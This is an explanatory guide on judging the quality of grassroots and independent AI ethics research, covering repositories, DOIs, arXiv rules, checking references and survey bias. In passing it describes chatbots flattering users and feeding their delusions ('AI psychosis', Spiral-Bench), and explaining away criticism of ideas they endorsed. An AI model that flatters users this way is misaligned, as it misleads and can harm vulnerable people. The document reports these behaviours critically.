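# Grassroots and non-institutional AI ethics research: how to judge its quality and trace its influence

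## Who does AI ethics research outside institutions, and why

AI ethics research covers how AI systems affect people, what values they should follow and who should decide. Universities, companies and government bodies produce much of it, but volunteers, independent researchers and people harmed by AI also do it, and often publish it themselves. A policy adviser who receives a sixty-page report on the values AI systems should have from an unfamiliar group can't tell from the title page whether the group did careful work, even if the report has an abstract, references and a DOI.

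A report like this is usually a preprint, a paper that its authors released before or without peer review. Well-known laboratories release preprints too, so the label alone doesn't mean a work is poor. The authors probably uploaded it to a repository, an online archive that stores research files and makes them citable, such as Zenodo, SocArXiv or arXiv.

A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent registered link to a file or record, so readers can find the same record years later even if its web address has changed. It is not evidence of quality, since datasets, slides and careless essays can all have one.

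Many repositories check that a submission is in scope and is not spam or fraud, but their moderators do not test the argument or rerun the analysis. In peer review, people who know the subject and did not write the work assess it, and they can ask for changes or advise against publication. Reviewers also miss errors, but an author who has been through review has at least had to respond to their comments.

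Non-institutional research is done without employment, funding or oversight from a university, company or government body. Grassroots research is the part of it that volunteers, or people affected by the subject, start and run themselves.

### The kinds of producer

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the best-known independent institute in the field, grew out of a dispute at Google. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led the company's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she and her managers fell out over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google described her departure as a resignation. She launched DAIR on 2 December 2021. In its launch statement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), DAIR promised research rooted in communities and free of large technology companies' influence, and named four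 funders: the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation. The Next Web reported an initial budget of $3.7 million in *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (2021). The institute joined Code for Science and Society, a non-profit that promotes the use of data to improve people's lives. DAIR describes its team as researchers, organizers and activists spread across North America, Europe and Africa.

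Few people who do AI ethics research outside institutions have large budgets. Volunteer collectives such as Masakhane, whose members build language technology for African languages, run largely on donated time. Other researchers write alone and publish under their own names. Zvi Mowshowitz, who comments on AI in his own newsletter, was among those who described "AI psychosis" in 2025, according to The Digital Minds Newsletter, a review of work on AI consciousness and moral status. The term refers to delusions that people develop while talking to chatbots, often because the chatbot agrees with whatever they believe. Work by one person often mixes research with commentary, so readers have to judge which parts are which.

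The same problem has led to a support group, the Human Line Project, which collects accounts from people harmed in this way and from their families. It has also led to Spiral-Bench, an independent test that the developer Sam Paech uses to measure how readily a chatbot feeds a user's delusions. People can make such tests without a laboratory if they have access to a model and some programming skill.

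Other groups work on whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. *Mapping the Field of Artificial Consciousness*, a directory compiled by the UK charity PRISM, lists ten non-profits and twelve academic entries. Eleos AI Research studies the possible welfare of AI systems and advises companies and policymakers. The Sentience Institute runs surveys and experiments on public attitudes. The Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network combines research with campaigning for the rights of AI systems that might be sentient.

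### A matter of degree

Few of these groups are wholly outside institutions. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Conscium, a private company, provided PRISM's seed funding. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* and later arranged for Eleos to do an outside assessment of model welfare. PRISM lists the report twice, once under Eleos and once under a centre at New York University, because people from both wrote it. It could therefore be classed as independent or academic work, depending on which author is considered.

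Employment can also make it hard to separate institutional from non-institutional research. Abhishek Gupta wrote the founder's note in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021). He directed the institute, a non-profit, while working as a machine learning engineer at Microsoft and sitting on a responsible-AI board there. Because the report disclosed this in his biography, readers can ask whether his work at Microsoft compromised the institute's treatment of the company, which is a better question than whether the institute is "really" independent.

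Foundation money keeps DAIR's researchers off company payrolls but makes the institute dependent on its funders. In Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, the interviewer pointed out that technology executives support or even lead most philanthropic organisations. Gebru answered that most of DAIR's grants were unrestricted, but that she did not know how long they would last and wanted the institute to earn revenue so that it would not start catering to a particular set of funders. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records an unrestricted grant of $800,000 in 2025, for general operating support over 22 months. The funder does not choose the projects under such a grant, but it still decides whether to renew it.

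Researchers outside institutions also work under less oversight, a difference that is easier to miss than money. A university researcher who interviews vulnerable people normally answers to an ethics committee, and a company researcher may need a manager's permission to publish. A lone author answers to nobody, so the findings can't be suppressed, but no one will catch a mistake or stop a harmful interview unless the author seeks help.

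### Why people work outside

The most obvious reason is freedom from an employer with a stake in the findings, as Gebru's case shows. In Satyanarayana's interview *Timnit Gebru* (2026), she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy", complained that researchers neglect basics such as keeping test data separate from training data, and called for funding from sources other than companies or the military. In October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, she accused the heads of leading AI companies of lobbying to police themselves (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026), an accusation that an employee of one of those companies would be unlikely to make.

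Researchers who leave institutions lose bargaining power, however. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) traced what researchers and engineers had achieved from inside companies and universities. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributed such successes to a shared culture and to bargaining power, because companies competed for scarce AI specialists and could not easily ignore them. An outside group has no labour to withdraw, so it has to rely on evidence, publicity or law.

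Some subjects also fit badly into academic careers. Raesetje Sefala, a DAIR fellow, used satellite images to study how racial segregation has persisted in South African neighbourhoods. Much of her contribution was the method for building the dataset, and Gebru told Communications of the ACM that such work is very difficult to publish in machine learning or computer science. Another DAIR study, by Milagros Miceli, examined data annotators, who label the data used to train AI systems. The annotators in Bulgaria were Syrian refugees. Most spoke Levantine Arabic, but their instructions were in English. Researchers who treat annotation only as a question of data quality can easily miss these circumstances.

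Some people do this research because they have experienced a problem directly. A worker who cannot understand the instructions, or a family whose relative has become deluded, knows of the problem before any researcher has identified it. The Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers research their own workplaces, starts from this kind of experience. Others work outside institutions because they cannot get in. They have no doctorate, post or grant, or they live far from the places that offer them.

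### Undone science

Sociologists call the gaps that researchers outside institutions try to fill "undone science". *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses the term for research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored although social movements or civil society organisations think it worth doing. Building on earlier work by co-author David Hess, the paper argues that elites set the agenda for both public and private funders. As research grows more technical and expensive, what gets studied therefore tends to follow the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. The paper stresses that this is only a tendency, since funders differ, elites disagree, and some projects need no outside grant. Much AI ethics research needs none, because interviewing annotators or sending test questions to a chatbot costs little compared with training a model.

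Their most useful case concerns air pollution. People living beside refineries in California and Louisiana suspected that emissions were making them ill, but there was little research on the question. From the mid-1990s they took their own samples with cheap devices called buckets, which an engineering firm had designed and an Oakland non-profit had adapted for wide use. A bucket collects air over a few minutes, so residents could sample during a flare or an accident. Regulators sampled for twenty-four hours every sixth day to get a general picture. Both groups' samples went through the same federally specified laboratory analysis. A US Environmental Protection Agency laboratory also checked the bucket's quality early on, which answered the charge that the device itself had produced the chemicals. In Norco, Louisiana, where residents had found very high concentrations, Shell began its own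 extensive monitoring programme in 2002.

Experts still dismissed some of the residents' claims, and on one point they had a case. Activists announced that a 2001 sample near a refinery in New Sarpy showed benzene at 29 times the legal limit. The measurement was sound, but Louisiana's limits were averages over eight hours or a year, so a sample of a few minutes could not show that anyone had broken them. The residents had also asked whether short peaks harm health. The official method left that question out, and Shell's programme, which looked at long-term averages, did not answer it either. Outside research often combines good data with an overstated headline and a question that professionals had not asked.

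Frickel and colleagues recognized that social movements can also hinder research. One of them had helped interview 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they avoided. Some did not work with primates because they feared animal rights activists. Alcohol researchers did not run trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, because campaigners had made anything short of abstinence taboo. Movements are also divided internally, so a group that speaks for "the affected" may represent only a fraction of them. At a British breast cancer charity, most of the women interviewed did not want to steer the science, while a marginal part of the wider movement pressed for research into environmental causes.

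### How outsiders became experts

The buckets show that outsiders can collect sound data, and the classic evidence on whether they can also master a difficult science comes from the AIDS epidemic. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) examines American activists who set out to change how researchers tested AIDS drugs. Few had scientific training. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for his fellow activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later called Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor.

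Learning the language was one of four ways the activists won credibility, according to Epstein. They also established themselves as the voice of the patients, which mattered because a trial fails if patients refuse to enrol or secretly break its rules. Third, they combined moral arguments with scientific ones. Trial participants were then largely middle-class white men, and the activists argued that opening trials to everyone affected by the epidemic would be fairer and would produce results that applied to more people. Finally, they took sides in disputes that scientists were already having. Some specialists wanted "fastidious" trials with uniform patients and clean data, while others wanted "pragmatic" trials that resembled ordinary medical practice. The activists backed the pragmatists, pointing out that strict rules drove desperate patients to lie about what else they were taking, which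 spoiled the data anyway.

AIDS activists got trials to admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines, and became full voting members of the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw AIDS drug development. Epstein (1996), in *Impure Science*, attributed this success partly to the activists' advantages and warned against romanticising it as pure knowledge from below. The leading activists were mostly white, well-educated, middle-class men, and the gay communities behind them had money, organisations and many professionals. Demonstrations of more than 1,000 people had also made officials pay attention. The activists who became experts grew apart from the others, dividing the movement into "lay experts" and "lay lay" members, and some leaders came to accept the strict trials they had once attacked.

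Both studies give good reason to expect that some outside research will be valuable, but they don't show how much. Frickel and colleagues had four cases and said they could not settle how far their findings generalise. Epstein's article had been cited 1,654 times by June 2024, according to the Google Scholar count Joubert gives in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*. His case became famous partly because the activists succeeded, and nobody writes the equivalent history of the groups that learned the vocabulary and were wrong. The AIDS activists also had patients' cooperation, which researchers needed, whereas a volunteer group with views on AI values seldom has anything comparable to offer or withhold.

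### Cheap papers and missing counts

Language models have since weakened one of the signals those activists relied on, command of a field's technical language. Before 2023, writing forty pages with a literature review, a methods section and a long list of references took weeks and required learning how specialists in the field write, which filtered out some careless writers. A chatbot can now produce a text of the same shape in an afternoon, sometimes with references to works that do not exist. Harrington had to use his vocabulary in front of virologists who could question him, whereas someone can post a preprint without being questioned and may have made no effort to learn the technical language in it.

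Work that shows signs of AI help can still be good. AI tools let a data worker with little academic English write up a real finding, and current models can carry out serious analysis. A report's polish is no longer evidence of good or bad work, so readers have to look at the data, the method and the people behind it.

Nobody appears to have published a count of grassroots AI ethics reports deposited in repositories. A count would be hard to make because authors describe their own affiliations and many groups are only partly independent. PRISM's directory covers a single subject, counts organisations rather than papers, and is labelled an incomplete first version. Claims that this literature is growing quickly are inferences from total repository submissions, which include those from universities and companies.

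## What a DOI and a repository listing show

Anyone with a file and an email address can usually get a DOI within minutes. On Zenodo, a free repository that the physics laboratory CERN runs for research in all subjects, the depositor opens an account, uploads the file and fills in a form with fields for the title, authors, description, related work and funding. When the depositor publishes the record, Zenodo sends those details and the record's web address to DataCite, a non-profit agency that registers the DOI without reading the file. The DOI then links to the record.

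The depositor writes almost everything on the repository page, including the authors' affiliations, and can enter a university's name without working there. Zenodo's *What can I do to avoid spam detection?* gives advice on filling in the form, but it is meant to help honest uploads get past the spam filter.

Some repositories have a person look at a paper before it appears and gets a DOI. Volunteer moderators do this at arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, and at SocArXiv, which covers the social sciences. But an author rejected by one repository can get a DOI from another. When arXiv stopped taking some kinds of computer science paper in 2025, the Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford authors to deposit them there and get a DOI immediately. An author without a university affiliation can try Zenodo, and readers of the resulting record won't know that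 another repository rejected the paper.

Authors who correct a file normally upload it as a new version. Zenodo gives each version its own DOI, plus a general DOI for the whole work that always leads to the newest version. Anyone who quotes a figure from a report should cite the DOI of the version they read, because the general DOI may later lead to a version with a different figure. arXiv gives each paper one DOI and numbers the versions v1, v2 and so on, and readers can open the old ones.

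arXiv treats an announced paper as permanent, and considers a request for removal only if the submitter had no legal right to license it. If arXiv later finds that a paper breaks its rules, it may withdraw the paper or add a warning to its comments field. Zenodo deletes spam, and leaves a short notice at the DOI of a withdrawn record so that links in old citations still work. According to its help page *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*, it has a separate procedure for research that contains disputed claims, and may remove such research or label it with links to peer reviews. Many weak papers never attract a review, so a record may lack a warning label only because no expert has looked at it.

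### Reading a record

On 24 April 2026 an independent researcher deposited *Open Letter* (2026), a complaint about arXiv's entry rules, on Zenodo. The top of the record gives the date, "Version v1", the type "Other" and the label "Open". These show that this is the first version, that the researcher did not class it as an article, and that anyone can download the file. The description further down the page gives one party's recollection of an exchange with arXiv's support staff. The page has the same layout as the record of a dataset from a large laboratory, so the layout is not evidence of the letter's quality.

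A long version history can be a good sign if the authors say what they changed and why. A report with four versions and no notes on the changes is harder to trust, and comparing the first and last versions can show whether a headline figure changed.

Many records give an author's ORCID, a free identifier that links a researcher's works to one name. SocArXiv requires one from the submitting author but checks only that the account exists and carries the right name, so a new ORCID with no other work on it proves little. One that leads to several years of related work is more useful. Zenodo also lets an organisation be listed as the author. If a record lists only a group, a policy adviser should ask who wrote the report and who will answer questions about it.

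A record may also link to the data, the code or the interview questions. Readers should open these links, since a depositor can link to an empty folder.

Zenodo has "communities", collections whose curators decide which records to include. *How does Zenodo deal with spam?* explains that Zenodo offers them because its own moderators are not experts in the subjects they handle and cannot judge scientific quality. Acceptance into a community is some evidence of quality if the curators are known specialists who turn work away. But any user can start a community, so a volunteer group can create one in its own name and accept its own reports into it. Readers therefore need to check who the curators are.

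The most valuable link on a record is one to a peer-reviewed version. Depositors enter these links themselves, so readers should follow the link to the journal or conference and check that the paper there has the same title, authors and main findings. Zenodo lists invented editorial boards and false claims of peer review among the misuse it removes.

### What the moderators let in

Moderators at Zenodo and other repositories do not assess whether a work is correct. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that runs the Open Science Framework (OSF), moderates only for spam and clear violations. SocArXiv has stricter checks but uses OSF's software, so its papers look much like those on OSF's general preprint server. SSRN, an Elsevier-owned repository popular in law and economics, and PhilArchive, an archive for philosophy, also post papers before peer review. arXiv's moderators have advanced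 degrees in their fields and also judge whether a paper is of scholarly interest, but they give authors no feedback.

Repositories differ in which kinds of text they refuse, and several of their rules affect grassroots work on AI values. Zenodo excludes opinion pieces and manifestos that have no research component. arXiv may decline papers that contain personal or political statements alongside the research. SocArXiv used to accept work from the humanities, but it now sends philosophy and religious studies to another archive, Knowledge Commons, partly because so much of the junk it received was in those subjects. It also refuses "proposed framework" papers that make large claims with little support, unless they have been peer reviewed or the author wins an appeal. Both rules will make it hard for a volunteer group to post a new theory of machine morality on SocArXiv.

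arXiv's computer science section has gone furthest. Since 31 October 2025 its moderators have considered review articles, which survey other people's research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them. arXiv announced this in *Attention Authors* (2025). The Decoder reported that such papers had never officially been among the types arXiv accepts, although moderators had let them in at their discretion, and that ordinary research papers, including those on the social impacts of technology, were unaffected. So a group that has surveyed two hundred data workers can still submit its results there, while a group that has written an essay on what AI companies owe those workers needs a journal or conference first. The rule has an odd consequence for readers. A recent position paper in that section should have passed peer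 review somewhere, whereas the research paper listed beside it may not have.

### Rules on AI use

Zenodo judges AI-assisted work by whether people did the research. Its policy, *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*, allows AI tools for editing, translation, coding and data analysis, and holds the depositor and the listed authors responsible for any errors the tools introduce. It bars AI tools as authors because a tool can't take responsibility or consent to publication. Depositors should disclose substantial use in the record's description, but Zenodo does not remove a record merely because they failed to. A description that doesn't mention AI is therefore very weak evidence that the authors didn't use it.

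SocArXiv is stricter. Under the policy it adopted in March 2026, moderators may reject a paper if the author fails to disclose AI use or describes it implausibly. Authors may use AI for translation, copy-editing or data analysis, but may not paste in paragraphs that a language model wrote. They also may not treat a model as a co-author or as a person to "interview" or hold a "dialogue" with.

The ban on dialogues excludes a common kind of amateur work on AI values, in which someone asks a chatbot what it wants or believes and publishes the conversation as a finding. Zenodo has no specific rule against dialogues. It excludes raw AI output offered as a research paper but accepts AI-generated material that is part of a documented method. Zenodo would probably accept a study that asked five models the same questions a hundred times each and reported how much the answers varied, but probably not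 a single long conversation.

While SocArXiv was still drafting its AI policy, it received a paper that its moderators would have accepted a few years earlier. The paper was dull but coherent, its statistics looked competent and its references appeared to be real. The author disclosed that AI tools had generated code, searched the literature and drafted almost all of the text, and said that a human had chosen the question and checked every citation. The current policy excludes such a paper because AI drafted the text. The moderators might well have accepted it if the author had concealed the AI use, since they cannot verify disclosures. Strict disclosure rules can put honest authors at a disadvantage, and readers should not mark a paper down simply because its authors admit to more AI use than others do.

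arXiv permits disclosed AI use, but punishes authors who don't check the results. They risk a year's suspension, for which its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples are references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Suspended authors can ask to return, but some must first submit work that has passed peer review, typically three times, before arXiv lifts all restraints.

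This may not catch many offenders. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* cites research by Zhenyue Zhao and others, including arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, which found nearly 150,000 invented references in preprints from 2025 alone. Some sites have stopped trying to keep AI-written papers out. aiXiv accepts them, and SocArXiv's policy mentions it as an example of where they can go.

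### Who may submit

A first-time author on arXiv needs an endorsement from someone who has already published there in the same field. Until January 2026, an email address from a university or research institute was enough. Mathematics authors can still get automatic endorsement, but *Math Endorsement* requires both an institutional address and a claim to a paper that a co-author has already submitted.

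arXiv endorsers vouch for very little. They are asked to know the author or see the paper, and to confirm that the paper suits the subject. They need not read it closely or check that it is right, though they should refuse an author who doesn't know the basic facts of the field. An independent author can look for an endorser among the arXiv papers that the draft cites, since a link at the foot of each abstract shows which of the paper's authors can endorse. The independent author can then send one of them the draft, but arXiv warns against emailing many people at once. The endorsement requirement favours people who already know someone in the field, and the process is slow for those who don't.

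*Open Letter* argues that arXiv's endorsement system is discriminatory. According to the letter, its author disclosed a disability and asked arXiv for an accommodation, and arXiv replied "we cannot make exceptions". The author had also proposed a provisional route, in which arXiv itself would review a first paper from someone with no endorser. One complaint can't show how many honest researchers the rule has kept out, and arXiv has not published a figure.

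Zenodo does not require an endorsement, but its spam filter treats an institutional email address as a strong sign that an upload is genuine. Zenodo gets very little spam from such addresses and a great deal from users of Gmail, Outlook and similar services. This is a reasonable way to sort spam, but it is unfair to a careful volunteer who uses Gmail. Zenodo may keep uploads by users it has not yet approved out of search engines, so a sound report can have a working DOI and still be nearly impossible to find. Independent authors can lower the risk by giving their full name, linking an ORCID, writing a specific title and description, and connecting the record to related work, though these steps don't improve the research and a spammer can take most of them too.

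Other repositories have also become wary of unaffiliated authors. SocArXiv says it is happy to host independent scholars, but that they send a disproportionate share of its spam and AI-generated submissions. The preprint server Engineering Archive (engrXiv) may ask them for further proof of identity. When it announced the extra checks, it said that some legitimate work would get caught up in them, and that its staff were reluctant to restrict unaffiliated authors because good engineering research also happens outside universities.

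### The flood and the cap

Engineering Archive received about 60 submissions a month until 2025, when the number rose to nearly 200. The server is small and has few volunteers, and it pays for hosting and a DOI for every worthless paper it accepts by mistake.

The numbers are far larger at arXiv. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. The increase began before chatbots, with submissions roughly doubling in the eight years to 2024, and they roughly doubled again in the next two.

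In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, Mark Hahnel (2026) calculated that arXiv grew by about 9% a year from 2017 to 2022, by 12%, 17% and 17% over the next three years, and by 25% in the first seven months of 2026. The database Dimensions counted 154,279 preprints across all servers in 2016 and 770,405 in 2025. These figures measure only volume, and much of the growth may be useful work that AI tools helped researchers finish sooner.

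On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris called this a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. She explained that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it.

Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This suggests that much of the growth comes from people who submit one or two papers each, whom a monthly limit of two cannot affect. The cap may still have helped, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

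The moderators base their case on the burden on volunteers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit large numbers of poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the volunteers' time. This delays good papers by days or weeks. The delay matters for a group without a university because it may only ever publish its work as a preprint.

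Hahnel, who founded the repository Figshare, opposes any system that requires people to have the right institution behind them before they can contribute. He asks readers to imagine 1,000 papers of which 100 are useful, and then 100,000 of which 1,000 are useful. The share of useful papers falls from a tenth to a hundredth, but there are ten times as many of them. He concedes that they are harder to find. Someone reading at random would have to open about a hundred papers to find a useful one, instead of ten. He also concedes what he calls the strongest objection to indiscriminate publishing, that authors get the benefit of making a claim while other people do most of the work of checking it. He hopes that AI will also make checking easier, and that authors will run such checks before they ask anyone else to read.

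The scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026) argued against the cap in a post that she said Claude had helped her organise. She argued that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should act against those authors. The cap counts only the person who clicks "submit", so a paper mill, a business that sells fake papers, can rotate its submitters. The cap instead restricts a laboratory that finishes three papers in the same month, or a student posting thesis chapters. Rejected papers also count towards it, which gives cautious authors a reason not to submit. She would prefer that arXiv automatically checked whether papers link to raw data, code and a history of the work, and fast-tracked those that do.

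Avasthi is right that the cap is badly targeted, and the October figure gives her argument some support. But her remedy is harder to carry out than she allows. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv has many possible tools, but that testing and deploying them takes a lot of work, and they soon go out of date because AI improves and users adapt. Checks on data trails would also be harder for some honest researchers to pass than for others. A group that has interviewed frightened workers, for example, may have promised never to release the recordings.

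The argument over the cap matters little to most grassroots groups, which seldom write three papers in a year. The endorsement requirement, the rule on position papers and the filters that flag private email addresses hinder them much more. A group's absence from arXiv is therefore poor evidence against its work, since it may have known nobody who could endorse it. A listing there is evidence in a paper's favour only in the limited ways described here.

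| Repository | What a listing establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zenodo | Someone made this file public on this date, and Zenodo has not removed it as spam or misuse | Whether the work is sound, the affiliations are true and the authors disclosed their use of AI |
| SocArXiv, since March 2026 | A moderator accepted it as social science from an author with an ORCID | Whether the findings hold, and whether the author told the truth about AI use |
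| arXiv, ordinary research paper | A moderator with expertise in the field found it in scope; a recent newcomer also had an endorser | Whether anyone has checked the argument or the data |
| arXiv, computer science review or position paper since 31 October 2025 | A journal or conference should have accepted it after peer review | How demanding that journal or conference was |
| Engineering Archive | A volunteer moderator let it through | Whether it is correct, and sometimes whether a person wrote it |
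| OSF | Someone posted it, and the staff have not removed it as spam | Everything about its quality |
| SSRN and PhilArchive | Someone posted a paper in the subjects the site covers | Whether any expert has reviewed it |
| aiXiv | The submitter chose a site that accepts work by language models | How much of the research a person did or checked |

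## Checking that the research was done and supports its claims

A repository record is weak evidence of quality, so a reader has to open the report itself. The first step is to check whether the authors did any research, and the second is to judge whether their evidence is strong enough to support their conclusions. This order saves time because most of the first step takes minutes, and the second is unnecessary if the research was never done.

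### Stage one: did research take place?

A reader can start with ten references picked at random, plus any that the main argument depends on. They can look up each title or DOI to confirm that the work exists, then read enough of it to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

Checking ten random references is a compromise between thoroughness and time. If a tenth of a long reference list is bad, ten checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one bad entry (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If a fifth is bad, the chance is 89%. Ten clean references make it unlikely that more than about a quarter of the list is bad, but they don't prove that the whole list is clean.

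A dead link or a wrong year in a citation is an ordinary mistake. Citing a work that doesn't exist is much more serious, because the authors can't have read it. Citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim falls in between, and how much it matters depends on whether the report's conclusion relies on that paper.

The next step is to check the data and the code. A survey of 200 people should have about 200 rows of data, and the dates and answers should look like those of real respondents. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows how well an independent researcher can document a study. Contreras preregistered the study, meaning he filed his plan before he collected the data, and then released the code, all the responses and ratings, and a list of every departure from the plan. Few volunteer groups will match that,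 but even those that must keep their recordings private can publish the interview questions, explain how they sorted the answers, and report how many people refused to take part.

A reader can then rerun one result, preferably the one in the headline. Sometimes this takes only a calculator. If a report claims that 81% of 30 respondents agreed, something is wrong, since 24 out of 30 is 80% and 25 out of 30 is 83%. If the result is something a chatbot said, the reader can give the same model the same prompt ten times.

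Readers can also look for a statement about AI use. Zenodo's *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* suggests that authors name the tools, the purpose and the parts of the work affected. If a report contains invented references, a claim that its authors used a chatbot only to correct grammar is hard to believe.

Heavy use of AI does not count against a report in itself, because AI systems now make real discoveries. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a compilation of public data up to August 2026, credits AI with finding at least 18 of the 39 security flaws disclosed in the encryption library OpenSSL that year. It also lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, found by a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude Fable model. Some of the people involved were not specialists. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training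 asked another of the company's models to find flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning.

Other people could check these results quickly by running the attack or working through the counterexample. The other checks matter more for a claim about which values AI should have, because it can't be tested as quickly.

Finally, a reviewer can search for earlier work, describing the phenomenon in ordinary words because authors who coin their own terms can miss a whole literature on the same subject. A chatbot can help, but it is better to ask it who has studied the phenomenon before than whether the idea is new. The reviewer should then check that the papers it lists exist. A report that repeats known findings may still be useful as a replication, unless its authors present it as a discovery.

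### Warning signs that moderators have published

SocArXiv and Zenodo have both published warning signs that their moderators look for. SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (2026) lists unsupported grand theories, sometimes with "fanciful equations", and papers that merge several major theories into a new "paradigm" without engaging with any of them. It lists untestable claims too, and long discussions of methods and data that never reach a result. Zenodo's moderators also look for internal contradictions and speculation presented as an established finding.

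An equation is easy to test. Suppose a report defines an AI system's moral maturity as M = E × C², where E is empathy and C is coherence. (This formula is invented, but the style is common.) How would anyone measure E, and in what units? Why is C squared and not doubled? What is M for an actual chatbot? If these questions have no answers, the equation doesn't support the claim, which then depends on the argument in the surrounding text.

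Readers can check whether a claim is testable by asking what observation would make the authors give it up. Some good work fails this test because it argues about what AI ought to value and makes no predictions. Under its policy, SocArXiv objects only to untestable claims "without justification", which leaves room for such work. If a paper has a methods section but no results, readers can look for details that only someone who had carried out the method could know, such as a count, a quotation from a participant or an account of what went wrong.

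These lists come from moderators' experience, and neither repository has published how often the signs are wrong. SocArXiv also distrusts papers written in many short sections with bullet points and numbered paragraphs, a format that many honest policy reports use. Its moderators expect language models to learn from the published rules and produce papers that technically comply. A warning sign is a good reason to look harder, but the absence of warning signs is only weak evidence that a report is sound.

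### A self-check for authors

Authors can apply a version of stage one to their own work before they publish. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025) is one such check, posted on the forum LessWrong for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. Typically, the chatbot has confirmed the discovery in a long conversation or with its memory of earlier chats turned on, the person has no peer-reviewed work in the area, and the write-up is full of words such as "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence". Consciousness and AI are among the most common subjects.

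The author begins the check with a leading model that has never seen the idea, on a new account or with memory and personalisation off. After deciding how much weight to give the answer, the author uploads a summary and asks whether the project is valid and new, and whether the mathematics is right. The prompt supplied in the post leaves out whose project it is, because chatbots tend to flatter work that users claim as their own. It also includes a statement that some people doing such projects have fooled themselves, and a question about whether that has happened here. Authors who get a critical answer will want to show it to the original chatbot, but eggsyntax warns against this because a chatbot that has already misled them will probably explain the criticism away.

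If an idea survives, the author should state a specific hypothesis, preregister an experiment that could prove it wrong, and run the experiment before asking other people to read the work. The version they read should be as short and plain as possible, with links to the data and the analysis.

One reader objected that plenty of science has no hypothesis or experiment, since people also build instruments, describe what they observe and find better explanations for old results. The reader thought it would be fairer to ask whether authors know the current state of the field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to others. eggsyntax largely agreed, but kept the stricter wording because people who have been fooled would assume that any exception applied to them. The objection matters a good deal for AI ethics. Someone who interviews forty data annotators may have no hypothesis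 to preregister, but should be able to say how they chose the forty and what they did with accounts that didn't fit.

### Stage two: opinion surveys

A report that passes stage one can still claim more than its evidence supports. In AI ethics the evidence usually comes from an opinion survey, transcripts of a model talking about itself, a home-made benchmark or a collection of cases, and each has its own weaknesses.

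In an invented example, a group asks the members of its own chat server whether AI should have a certain value. Of the 200 people who answer, 162 (81%) say yes. The group announces that four in five people want AI to have this value and gives a 95% confidence interval of 76–86%.

The arithmetic is correct: 0.81 ± 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 200) comes to 0.81 ± 0.054. But the formula accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and these people chose to join the server and then chose to answer, which introduces self-selection bias.

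A little algebra shows how much it can matter. Let p be the true share of supporters in the population, and suppose that supporters are k times as likely as everyone else to end up among the respondents. The share of supporters in the survey, s, is then

s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

If 81% of respondents say yes (s = 0.81) and supporters were five times as likely to answer as everyone else (k = 5), then support in the whole population is p = 0.81 / (0.81 + 5 × 0.19) = 0.81 / 1.76 = 0.46, or 46%. For example, if 1,620 of 3,520 people support the idea, and 10% of supporters answer but only 2% of the others do, the group receives 162 yeses and 38 noes, which is 81% yes.

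| How many times as likely supporters were to answer | Support in the population that would give 81% |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 81% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 30% |

The majority disappears once the ratio passes about 4.3. A ratio that high is plausible because a server devoted to AI values will attract people who already hold strong views about them, and the true ratio can't be estimated from the group's data. Collecting more answers of the same kind wouldn't fix this. With 2,000 respondents and the same split, the interval would shrink to 79–83%, but a ratio of 5 would still turn a true share of 46% into an observed 81%.

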